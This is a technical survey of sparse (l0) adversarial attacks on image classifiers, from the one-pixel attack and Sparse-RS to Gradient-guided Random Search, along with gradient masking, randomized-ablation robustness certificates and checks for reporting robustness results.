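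Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with a successful dense perturbation from their l2 attack. It estimates how much each change contributes by multiplying the change by the gradient, then restores the least useful element to its original value. It runs the l2 attack again on the remaining elements and repeats the process until that attack fails. This method directly tries to minimize the number of changes, but every round requires another complete l2 attack. A restored element also cannot be changed again, even if it would have belonged to the smallest set.

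The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues needs only the network's output scores. It keeps a population of candidates, each consisting of a pixel position and a colour, or several of each if more than one pixel may change. It makes each new candidate by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third, and replaces the parent only if the new candidate does better. The attack fixes the number of pixels in advance, so Modas and colleagues estimated minimum counts by starting at one pixel and increasing the number until the attack succeeded.

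CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2019, also uses only the scores. It begins by testing every pixel separately at the eight extreme colours, where each channel is either 0 or 1. If one of these changes fools the network, the search is over. Otherwise, it ranks them by how far they moved the decision, makes a separate ranking for each possible wrong class, and combines changes from near the top. When it uses the top N changes, it picks the one at rank i with probability

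P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the first change is 199 times as likely to be picked as the last. CornerSearch tries many random combinations of two changes, then of three, and so on until one succeeds. Because no combination depends on the result of an earlier one, CornerSearch can test them in large batches and cannot get stuck after a bad first choice. But it ranks the changes only by their separate effects, so in the three-pixel example it would rank a and b at the bottom. It also needs many queries for large images. On ImageNet, the ranking alone takes 401,408 queries per image.

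The same work introduced PGD0, a version of projected gradient descent for attackers who have the gradient and a fixed budget of k pixels. Each iteration takes a dense gradient step and then finds the allowed image closest to the result. It clips every colour to the valid range, calculates how much closer to that result the image would be if each pixel's change were kept, and keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest gain. The other pixels return to their original values. *Sparse-PGD* reports that PGD0 is very likely to get trapped in local maxima. The pixels it has already changed usually have large changes, and an unchanged pixel would need a larger gain from a single step to replace one of them.

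### Limiting the total change instead

Another approach replaces the count with the l1 norm, the total amount of change. The set of perturbations with a limited total is convex, so gradient methods work better on it. The l1 norm also favours sparse solutions. If the margin is linear and there are no other limits, an attack with a fixed total reduces the margin most by putting all the change into the element with the steepest gradient.

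SparseFool, the attack of Modas and colleagues, uses this idea on a local linear model of the network:

1. A fast l2 attack called DeepFool finds a nearby image just across the decision boundary.
2. SparseFool treats the boundary as flat at that point and computes the direction perpendicular to it.
3. It moves the element with the largest weight in that direction far enough to cross the flat boundary. If the element reaches the end of its valid range first, SparseFool leaves it there and moves the element with the next largest weight.
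4. If the network still gives the original label because the real boundary curves away, the procedure starts again from the new image.

An earlier version of the attack without the third step fooled a VGG-16 network on nearly all ImageNet images by changing about 19 pixels on average, but many of the new values were outside the valid range. Clipping them to that range reduced the success rate to 13%. SparseFool also has a setting for how far beyond the estimated boundary it aims. Aiming further makes the attack succeed more often and in fewer rounds, but also changes more pixels.

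Even on a perfectly linear model, though, the perturbation with the smallest total change may not change the fewest elements. Suppose the attacker has to lower the margin by 1. Two elements each lower it by 3 per unit of change but can move by at most 0.2. A third lowers it by 2 per unit and can move by up to 0.6. The l1 solution moves one of the first two elements by 0.2 and the other by about 0.133, for a total change of about 0.333 across two elements. Moving only the third element by 0.5 also works, and changes one element instead of two, though the total change is larger. SparseFool would choose the first solution because it ranks elements by weight, regardless of how far each can move.

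The valid range also affects attacks with a fixed l1 budget. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best linear step when every value must stay between 0 and 1. The step moves elements to their limits, starting with those that have the steepest gradients, until the total change reaches the budget, ε. In a random image, an element can move by 0.5 on average, so the step changes about 2ε elements. With ε = 12, a common budget for CIFAR-10, that is about 24 of the 3,072 channel values, compared with one if there were no valid range.

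The l1-APGD attack starts with steps that change 20% of the elements, because sparser steps would make progress too slow. At regular checkpoints, it counts the elements changed in the best perturbation so far and sets the next steps to change two-thirds as many. It reduces the step size when this count stops falling. A stronger version limits the total change to 3ε and then 2ε during the first 60% of its iterations, and to ε for the rest.

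After each step, l1-APGD finds the closest image that satisfies both the l1 limit and the valid range of pixel values. Earlier attacks applied the l1 limit first and then clipped the pixel values, so they left part of the allowed l1 change unused and could not reach some allowed images.

The l1-APGD attack is a strong test of l1 robustness, but its objective doesn't count how many elements change. An l1 distance of 12 could come from turning 12 channel values from black to white or from moving all 3,072 values by about one intensity level out of 255. *Sparse-PGD* cites experiments in which a strong ensemble of l1 attacks fooled models with non-sparse perturbations that an attack with sparse steps had missed. An l1 attack can therefore suggest which elements matter, but the number of elements it changes is only an upper limit on the minimum needed to fool the model.

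### Four current attacks and an ensemble

Newer attacks work directly with the number of changes. In the table, a forward pass, which computes the network's output, counts as one unit of computation, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two.

| Attack | Goal | Access | What it counts | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | smallest count | gradients | channel values | 3 units |
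| Sparse-PGD | error within a fixed budget | gradients | pixels | 3 units |
| Sparse-RS | error within a fixed budget | output scores | pixels or channel values | 1 unit |
| sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) | error within a fixed budget | gradients | pixels | up to 7 units |
| Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) | error within a fixed budget | gradients | pixels | 3 units |

In the *σ-zero* experiments, a backward pass counts as one query, so Sparse-RS gets 2,000 steps for every 1,000 steps of σ-zero. Under the convention in the table, Sparse-RS would get 3,000.

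### σ-zero: shrink a successful perturbation

σ-zero minimises a sum of two terms. The first is a loss that is at least 1 while the network is right and exactly 0 once it is wrong. The second is the smooth version of the l0 count, divided by the number of elements so that it stays between 0 and 1. With the default σ of 0.001, a change of about 8 intensity levels out of 255 counts as half an element. The attack starts from the original image and repeats these steps:

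1. Compute the gradient of the sum and divide it by its largest absolute value, so that the largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move the perturbation against this gradient, by a step size that starts at 1 and shrinks over the run, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. If the network is now wrong, raise the threshold slightly. If it is right, lower it slightly.
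5. If the network is wrong and the count is the lowest so far, save the perturbation.

At the start, the smooth count has a zero gradient, so only the loss determines the first step. The threshold then removes every element whose gradient is less than 30% of the largest. Without the normalisation in step 1, the same threshold could remove every element on a network with small gradients and almost none on one with large gradients.

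Once the network misclassifies the input, the gradient of the loss is zero and only the smooth count affects the updates. With the default σ, the count's derivative is about 100 times as large for a change of 0.1 as for a change of 0.5. Small changes therefore shrink toward zero, and the rising threshold removes them. Eventually the attack removes too many changes and the network classifies the input correctly again, so the loss affects the updates again and the threshold falls. The attack crosses the decision boundary repeatedly in this way and keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changes.

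Without the threshold, the attack changed every element by a small amount, because many tiny changes add little to the smooth count. Minimising the count used to be much slower. On one robust ImageNet model, a leading earlier method, which starts from an image that is already misclassified, took 205 seconds per image, while σ-zero took 2.8 seconds and needed slightly fewer changes.

σ-zero's results need care when the budget is in pixels, because it counts channel values. It prefers a perturbation that changes one channel in each of 12 pixels to one that changes all three channels in each of five, since 12 is less than 15. For a pixel count, the second is much better. This puts σ-zero at a disadvantage in pixel tests, whatever the quality of its search.

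### Sparse-PGD: separate the places from the colours

Sparse-PGD represents the perturbation as the product of a magnitude and a mask. The magnitude holds a proposed change for every channel of every pixel, and the mask has a one for each pixel that changes and a zero for the rest. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 20 pixels, the magnitude has 3,072 entries and the mask has 1,024, of which 20 are ones.

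The magnitudes of the pixel changes are easy to optimise because only the valid range of pixel values limits them. Each step moves them by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The mask, which selects the pixels to change, is harder to optimise because each pixel is either on or off. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a continuous score and switches on the k pixels with the highest scores. To update the scores, it ignores the cut-off at k and computes the gradient as if every pixel were partly switched on. A pixel's score rises if changing it by its current magnitude would raise the loss.

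The attack comes in two versions, which differ in how they update the magnitudes. The projected version uses the true gradient, which is zero wherever the mask is zero. With 20 pixels switched on, it updates at most 60 magnitudes per step, three per pixel. This refines the colours of those pixels, but the others keep their old magnitudes, which are random at first. A potentially useful pixel may therefore look useless because its proposed colour is bad. The unprojected version computes the gradient with the continuous scores in place of the mask, so it also improves the colours of pixels that are switched off. It explores more widely, but its updates no longer match the image given to the network.

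Small changes in the scores often leave the top k pixels unchanged, so the attack can stall. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive steps without success, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores for all the pixels.

The method can also attack groups of pixels. For patches of three by three pixels, it scores each of the 900 possible patch positions in a CIFAR-10 image, selects the best ones and adds a patch to the mask at each. The same procedure works with rows, columns or arbitrary shapes.

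Sparse-PGD moves to every new perturbation it computes, whether or not the loss improved. This saves no computation, because the attack has to run the network anyway. Moving every time can also take the search away from a good set of pixels when the gradient is misleading.

### Sparse-RS: keep only what works

Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It begins with k random pixels and gives each a random extreme colour. At every step, it restores a few of them to their original values and gives random extreme colours to the same number of new, randomly chosen pixels. It runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the loss falls. For an ordinary attack, the loss is usually the margin, so the search ends when the margin becomes negative.

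Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels per step as the search proceeds. With 50 pixels, 10,000 queries and the usual ImageNet setting, it swaps seven or eight pixels per step at first and one at the end. Large swaps can quickly improve a poor set of pixels early on, but they would probably damage the set later, when most of it is useful.

An attack that swaps pixels at random needs far fewer steps if it uses the loss to decide which swaps to keep. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simple model. An image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them helpful to the attacker, and the attack succeeds once 10 of its 20 changed pixels are helpful. If none are helpful yet, a random swap adds a helpful one with probability 50/1,004, so the first improvement takes about 20 steps on average. Once nine are helpful, the next improvement takes about 45 steps, because only 41 helpful pixels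 remain outside the set and the swap must also remove one of the 11 unhelpful pixels in it. Reaching ten takes about 300 steps in total, compared with around 70 million for a search that ignored the loss and had no information about which pixels help.

In the model, every helpful pixel is equally useful and none depends on another, so real attacks can be slower. Still, Sparse-RS often needs few queries. On ImageNet with a budget of 50 pixels, half of its attacks on a VGG network succeeded within 88 queries, although the average was 737 because a few images needed far more.

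### Sparse-AutoAttack: run three searches

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. If any attack succeeds on an image, that image counts as a failure for the model, and the remaining attacks skip it.

Each of the two gradient attacks uses the equivalent of 3 forward passes per step, and Sparse-RS uses 1, for a total of up to 7. An image that survives all three attacks takes the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes to test. An image that the first attack breaks takes far fewer, so testing a robust model takes longer than testing a fragile one.

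*Sparse-PGD* explains why the ensemble omits some techniques from the original AutoAttack, the standard test for dense perturbations. Adaptive step sizes, momentum and a special loss function did not help when the number of changed pixels was limited. Targeting particular wrong classes did not help either, because one longer search for any wrong class achieved more with the same amount of computation.

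### GRS: the gradient proposes and the loss decides

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search, an attack meant to replace the ensemble with a single search. Like Sparse-RS, it always keeps k pixels changed and replaces a few of them at each step, but it uses the gradient to choose which pixels to swap and what colour to give the new ones.

The gradient supplies two scores. The add score of an unchanged pixel is the largest drop in the margin that the gradient predicts if the pixel takes any valid colour. For a pixel with original channel values x and gradients g, it is

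add score = sum over channels of max(−g(1 − x), g·x)

The drop score of a changed pixel is the gradient's estimate of how much its current change v lowers the margin:

drop score = −(sum over channels of g·v)

The scores only influence the proposal. GRS standardises each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then picks pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the standardised score and T is a temperature. The choice is nearly random when the temperature is high, while at a low temperature GRS nearly always picks the highest-scoring pixels. When choosing pixels to remove, it reverses the sign of the scores so that the least useful pixels are the most likely to be picked.

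Five rules govern the search:

1. **Keep a swap only if the true loss falls.** The gradient describes tiny changes, while an attacked pixel may go from black to white. Accepting every swap instead left between 9 and 29 percentage points more of the test images unbroken, a larger effect than any other rule had.
2. **Follow the add ranking loosely.** GRS uses a temperature of 4, at which a pixel two standard deviations above the mean is only 1.6 times as likely to be picked as an average one. At a temperature of 1, the search kept proposing the same few pixels, and on one ImageNet model it left 13.0% of the images unbroken instead of 7.4%.
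3. **Follow the drop ranking more closely.** Here the temperature is 1. A pixel's current contribution is often easier to estimate than the effect of a change not yet made. On four robust ImageNet models, the drop score had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effect, while the add score's was only 0.06 to 0.12.
4. **Set the colour once, using the sign of the gradient.** Each channel of a new pixel goes to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient favours. On robust CIFAR-10 models, this was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Spending further steps on colours brought no benefit.
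5. **Don't propose the same pixel twice before a swap succeeds.** Until then, the image and its gradient stay the same, so the rankings do too. GRS keeps a list of pixels it has tried and clears the list after a success, or when too few untried pixels remain.

The evidence for the rules is uneven. The researchers chose the third and fifth rules using two ImageNet models. On separate images, combining those two rules with the absence of colour steps helped on all four robust ImageNet models but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

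### One swap on a toy image

A grey-scale image with six pixels and a budget of three shows how the rules interact. Pixels A, B and C are already changed, and D, E and F still have their original values. If v stands for the change to each pixel, the margin is

margin = 1.7 − v_A + 0.4v_B − 0.5v_C − 2v_D + 2.5v_D² + v_E − 0.4v_F

The current changes have lowered the correct class's lead from 1.7 to 0.3, so the network still classifies the image correctly. The search is at a late stage and swaps one pixel at a time.

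| Pixel | Original value | Current value | Gradient | Score | Chance of selection (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | drop 0.9 | 6% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | drop 0.2 | 55% |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.5 | drop 0.3 | 40% |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.0 | add 1.6 | 45% |
| E | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | add 0.7 | 30% |
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | add 0.2 | 25% |

The most likely proposal restores B and changes D. The gradient for D is negative, so GRS makes D white, a change of 0.8. Restoring B should raise the margin by 0.2 and changing D should lower it by 1.6, so the predicted margin is −1.1. But for a change this large, the squared term cancels the entire effect of changing D, and the true margin is 0.5. This is worse than the current 0.3, so GRS rejects the swap, which Sparse-PGD would have made.

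GRS excludes B and D from the next proposal and recomputes the probabilities. C now has an 88% chance of being chosen as the pixel to restore, and E has a 62% chance of being chosen as the pixel to change. The gradient for E is positive, so E becomes black. The margin is now 1.7 − 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the attack has succeeded without changing more than three pixels.

Sparse-RS would choose among 18 equally likely swaps here: three pixels to restore, three to change, and black or white for the new one. Only two of these swaps lower the margin, and both succeed, so it would need nine attempts on average. Each attempt takes 1 unit, while each of GRS's two steps takes 3, so the random search would take 9 units on average, compared with 6 for GRS.

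The same trade-off applies to real networks. A gradient-guided step takes three times as much computation as a random one, so it has to find improvements about three times as often to be as efficient. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, swaps from a simpler guided search without the third and fifth rules were accepted 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as those from Sparse-RS early in the search. By step 1,000, the ratio had fallen to between 2.1 and 4.6. The gradient therefore helps most at the beginning, and on some models random swaps may be more efficient later.

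GRS's reduction in computation is clearer against the ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack. GRS needs at most 30,000 units for 10,000 steps, while sparse-AutoAttack needs up to 70,000. On one graphics card, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the three members of the ensemble took 527 to 699 seconds when each ran on every image. The ensemble normally skips images it has already attacked successfully, which narrows the gap on fragile models.

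## How far can a measured count be trusted?

A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the minimum count, and a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Attacks therefore tend to overestimate minimum counts and robust accuracy, and the error can be very large.

*Sparse-PGD* reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD0, the projected-gradient attack of 2019. With a budget of 20 pixels, the network's robust accuracy was 56.0% under PGD0, but 2.9% under Sparse-RS, the random search, and 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack. Anyone who had tested the network only with PGD0 would have concluded that it was robust on more than half of the test images.

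### How much attacks disagree

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran several attacks on the same images, for 10,000 steps each. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. In the last column, an image counts as a failure if either sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) or Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) succeeded on it.

| Model and pixel budget | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | sAA or GRS |
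|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, CIFAR-10, k = 20 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10, k = 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| XCiT, ImageNet, k = 50 | 30.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 trained against l-infinity attacks, CIFAR-10, k = 20 | 9.4% | 15.7% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-18 trained against l2 attacks, CIFAR-10, k = 20 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |

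The first two networks were adversarially trained with Sparse-PGD, sAT in the ordinary way and sTRADES with a variant called TRADES. On sAT, the attack used in training leaves about 75% of the images unbroken, more than twice as many as Sparse-RS leaves.

On XCiT, a transformer network trained against l-infinity attacks, the order is reversed. ImageNet images have far more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, and Sparse-RS picks new pixels at random. Doubling the budget to 100 pixels widens the gap, with Sparse-RS at 34.0% and the better Sparse-PGD run at 15.8%. Random search can also fail on a defended model. *Sparse-PGD* tests a traffic-sign network trained against PGD0 with a budget of 600 pixels. Sparse-RS left 37.6% of the images correctly classified, and both versions of Sparse-PGD left none.

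Such disagreements can change which model looks better. Of the two networks at the bottom of the table, the one trained against l2 attacks looks more robust under Sparse-RS and GRS but less robust under Sparse-PGD and sparse-AutoAttack. Combining the results gives the two networks scores of 3.9% and 3.8%, a difference of about two images in 2,000.

Even the combined figures are only upper limits. On sTRADES, GRS broke 100 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 33 that GRS missed, so each search overlooks some errors. Longer runs also find more. An earlier version of GRS left 58.0% of the sTRADES images unbroken after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000.

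### Why the gradient misjudges a pixel

Gradient attacks rely on a first-order prediction, which assumes that the margin keeps changing at its current rate. If g is the gradient of the margin with respect to one pixel's C channels, and v is the change to those channels, the predicted change in the margin is g·v.

That prediction would be exact if the gradient stayed the same all the way from the old colour to the new one. Suppose instead that it can vary by at most λ per unit of distance. A fraction t of the way along, it differs from g by at most λt‖v‖₂. Adding up the resulting error over the whole change gives

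|true change − g·v| ≤ ∫₀¹ λt‖v‖₂² dt = λ‖v‖₂² / 2 ≤ λC / 2

The last step holds because each channel can move by at most 1. In the toy image of the previous section, changing pixel D seemed likely to lower the margin by 1.6 but had no effect. The gradient there varies at a rate of λ = 5 and the pixel moves by 0.8, so the bound allows an error of 5 × 0.8² / 2 = 1.6, which matches the error that occurred.

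If a pixel changes by only 8/255 per channel, a common l-infinity limit, the effect predicted from the gradient is about 32 times smaller than for a full change, but the bound on the prediction's error is about 1,000 times smaller. An l-infinity attack can also take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, whereas a search that swaps whole pixels makes the full change at once.

The bound explains why predictions can fail, but not how often. In ReLU networks, the gradient can jump abruptly, so the bound holds only within regions where the gradient is smooth. The GRS researchers did not estimate λ, but measured the errors directly. They stopped a search just before step 1,000, took 64 images that the network still classified correctly, and computed the true effect of changing each remaining pixel to the colour chosen using the gradient.

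| Model | Correlation between predicted and true change in margin |
|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training | −0.09 |
| sAT | −0.29 |
| sTRADES | −0.13 |
| Five ImageNet networks | −0.21 to 0.04 |

These images had already survived almost 1,000 steps, so the correlations describe the harder cases. The gradient may be more reliable on images that fail early.

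The pixels that look most promising can be among the worst to change. On one robust ImageNet network, changing a pixel from the top 0.1% should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020.

### Gradient masking

Researchers speak of gradient masking when a model's gradients give an attacker little useful guidance even though successful perturbations exist. One warning sign is a robust accuracy that hardly falls as the budget grows. On sAT, the two kinds of attack gave the following results for the same 1,000 images:

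| Pixel budget | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better Sparse-PGD run | 80.1% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | 73.0% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 19.5% |

Sparse-PGD breaks only about 8% more of the images when it can change six times as many pixels. The Sparse-RS results show that the network is much less robust at 30 pixels than this suggests, and that Sparse-PGD misses most of the available errors.

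Adversarial training may encourage this. The training loss falls when the attack fails, either because no successful perturbation exists within the budget or because the gradient leads the attack away from one. There is good evidence that the second happens at least sometimes on sAT and sTRADES. The correlations are negative, and the gradient picks the best of the eight extreme colours in 13% and 11% of cases, about as often as a random choice.

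The two papers explain the failure differently. *Sparse-PGD* attributes masking to the shape of the allowed set. After each gradient step, the attack has to cut the perturbation back to at most k changed pixels, which can move it far from the direction of the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attributes the failure to accepting every step without checking whether the loss improved.

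The experiment described earlier, in which GRS accepted every proposed swap, supports the second explanation. Robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 87.2% on sTRADES, close to the network's 89.8% accuracy on the full test set without an attack. It rose from 26.4% to 43.7% on XCiT, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on a normally trained ImageNet ResNet-50. So bad predictions weaken the attack much less when the search can reject them. This doesn't rule out the first explanation, since the experiment did not vary the allowed set.

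On sTRADES, GRS breaks a larger share of images than Sparse-RS does, by 3.4 percentage points. This remains unexplained, because none of the measurements of single changes gives a reason to expect gradients to help there.

### Do ensembles of minimum-count attacks solve the problem?

Minimum-count attacks can estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined such attacks and asked how close a limited amount of computation comes to the best result available from all of them.

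Their l0 pool contained three gradient attacks (σ-zero, PDPGD and FMN), plus random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. For each image, they took the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. The curve drawn from these minimums is the "attack frontier". They then scored each smaller ensemble by how much of the frontier's reduction in robust accuracy it achieved across all budgets. A score of 100% means that the ensemble's curve matches the frontier.

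A greedy procedure chose how to divide the l0 ensemble's queries, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query. On 13 models not used to choose the division, the ensemble scored 92.5% to 99.4% with 4,000 queries and 98.1% to 99.8% with 12,000. σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 queries, and 7,600 of those went to restarts and targeted runs, so repeating a good search from different starting points apparently helped more than extending a single run.

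A score of 98% means that the ensemble is close to the best attack in the pool, but that attack may be far from the true minimum. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the evaluation unreliable for models with masked gradients. On sTRADES, the ensemble scored 98.1% with 12,000 queries. But in the GRS experiments, σ-zero alone left 85.8% of the sTRADES images unbroken at 20 pixels, compared with 58.0% for GRS. Part of that gap exists because σ-zero minimises changed channels instead of pixels, and the ensemble may well do better than σ-zero. The pool's frontier could still be far too high for this model.

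The same problem limits a shortcut that the paper recommends. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new model early, because more queries can only lower its curve. This is sensible if everyone agrees to use the same ensemble, but a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve even further. Proving that one model is more robust than another requires an upper limit for the weaker model and a lower limit for the stronger one.

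### Lower limits by exhaustive search

The direct way to get a lower limit is to try every possible change. Ruan and colleagues' method does this for all single pixels, then all pairs, and so on. If no choice of t pixels changes the label, the minimum count is at least t + 1. The method also builds successful perturbations from the most damaging changes, which gives an upper limit, and the two limits eventually meet.

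In Ruan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the search reached three pixels on images reduced to 14 by 14, and two pixels on full-size images. A full-size image has 784 pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, not counting the choice of grey levels. On the reduced images, the average safe radius was 2.1 pixels.

The search tries a grid of values for each pixel, so the proof also requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change between grid points. Checking every possible pixel value in an ordinary digital image would make this limit unnecessary, but a CIFAR-10 pixel has 256³ possible colours, so testing every one-pixel change to an image would take about 17 billion images.

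### Certificates from random ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, avoid the search by changing the classifier. Their method makes many copies of the image, each showing r randomly chosen pixels and hiding the rest. A base network trained on such copies labels each one, and the most common label is the final answer. This combined system is called a smoothed classifier.

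Suppose an attacker changes k of the image's N pixels. A copy that hides all k changed pixels looks exactly the same as it would have without the attack, so the base network gives it the same label. The attack can affect only copies that show at least one changed pixel. Their share of all possible copies is

Δ = 1 − C(N − k, r) / C(N, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. No label's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than Δ. If the top label has more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes on the original image, it keeps a majority after any change to k pixels, and the prediction stays the same.

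For a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, of which each copy shows 50, the chance that 10 changed pixels are all hidden is

(974/1024) × (973/1023) × … × (965/1015) ≈ 0.605

Each factor is the chance that one more changed pixel is hidden, given that the earlier ones are. So Δ is about 0.395, and the top label needs more than about 89.5% of the votes. With 92%, it keeps at least 52.5% under any ten-pixel attack. With 85%, it might fall to 45.5%, so the method gives no certificate, even though there may be no successful attack.

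Nobody can run the base network on every possible copy, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from random samples. They use 1,000 copies to identify the top label and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share of the vote, with 95% confidence. In the example, the top label would need about 90% of the sampled votes. Because the vote is sampled, the proof has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

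Showing more pixels makes the base network more accurate but makes each copy more likely to include a changed pixel. The median certified count in the table is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| Dataset | Pixels shown | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 |
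| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 of 50,176 | 62.5% | 11 |

The accuracy cost is considerable. The corresponding networks without smoothing scored 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet.

The formula also limits how many changed pixels a certificate can cover. A certificate of this kind requires Δ to be below 0.5, since no label can receive more than all the votes. With 50 pixels shown on CIFAR-10, the limit is 13 changed pixels. At 20 changed pixels, the usual budget for attack tests, Δ is about 0.64, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the label. On ImageNet with 1,000 pixels shown, the limit is 34, and the median among images certified for the correct label was 33. Most of those images must have had nearly unanimous votes, and the number of pixels shown kept their certificates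 from being larger.

### Tighter certificates, and what they leave out

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same smoothed classifier more closely. An attack can lower the top label's probability by at most Δ and raise the runner-up's by at most Δ, so the prediction is safe if the gap between them exceeds 2Δ.

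The evaluation used 500 images from each dataset, with 100,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence. The percentages below are the shares of images certified for the correct label.

| Changed pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi | 70.4% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 64.6% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues | 74.6% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, Levine and Feizi | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
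| ImageNet, Jia and colleagues | 63.4% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 60.8% |

The gain comes from better estimates of the vote shares. When Jia and colleagues used the same estimates with the older method, they got identical results.

Certificates designed for dense perturbations do much worse. Changing k colour pixels can move an image by an l2 distance of up to √(3k), so an l2 certificate has to cover a distance of about 1.73 to guarantee robustness to a change in one pixel. One well-known l2 method certified only 11.8% of the CIFAR-10 images against one changed pixel and none against four.

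Jia and colleagues also proved that their certificate for the top label is tight. No larger count can be certified from the vote shares alone, because some base network with the same shares could fail or end in a tie after one more change. The network in use may be much more robust than that worst case, but proving so would require information about how it works. The method is designed not to use such information so that it can apply to any network.

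### How close are the two limits?

Levine and Feizi attacked their smoothed MNIST classifier with a black-box method called the Pointwise attack. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, while the median certified count was 8. If both medians describe the same population of images, the median minimum count lies between 9 and 31. This range is wide, and either bound could be loose. The certificate assumes the worst possible base network, and a stronger search might have needed fewer pixels than the Pointwise attack. Each attack query required classifying 10,000 copies of an image, so the researchers ran the attack on only 275 images.

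Levine and Feizi also take it as evidence of a tight certificate that their certified 8 pixels are close to the 9 that the same attack needed on an ordinary MNIST network. But the certificate gives a lower limit only for the smoothed classifier, so its tightness can be judged only against the 31 pixels that the attack needed on that classifier.

Certificates can, however, settle some comparisons between models. Jia and colleagues certify 63.6% of their CIFAR-10 images at five pixels. At the same budget, robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack is 5.7% for a network with ordinary training and 44.3% for the l-infinity-trained PreAct ResNet-18 in the first table. The smoothed classifier is more robust than either of these, and no future attack can change that. The tests used different samples of images, but the gaps are much too large for that to matter. The comparison with sAT remains open,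 because the best attack at five pixels leaves it with 71.2% accuracy and its true robust accuracy could be above or below 63.6%.

### Checks before reporting a count

- Report an attack's count as "at most" and a certified count as "at least". Give the unit, and say whether a certificate applies to the original network or a smoothed version of it.
- Run the model again on every successful image. The GRS researchers confirmed for every attack that the model gave a wrong answer, that no more than k pixels differed and that all values were within the valid range.
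- Use at least one attack that follows gradients and one that does not, and count an image as broken if either succeeds. If the model comes from adversarial training, include attacks that played no part in the training.
- Plot robust accuracy against both the budget and the number of steps. A curve that stays nearly flat as the budget grows suggests masking. If the curve is still falling at the last step, the search needs more time. *Sparse-PGD* found that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 steps.
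- Choose the attack's settings on one set of images and report results on another. Default settings may be too weak, and *Sparse-PGD* had to tune Sparse-RS to get its best results.
- Compare attacks on the same images, and count those that only one of them breaks. The exact McNemar test asks whether that split is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. On sTRADES, the split between GRS and sparse-AutoAttack was 100 to 33, which is very unlikely to be chance.
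- Give the number of images and repeat the search with different random seeds. For a robust accuracy of 26.4% on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is about 2.7 percentage points. Changing the seed had a smaller effect on GRS, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.5 points on ImageNet at 50 pixels.
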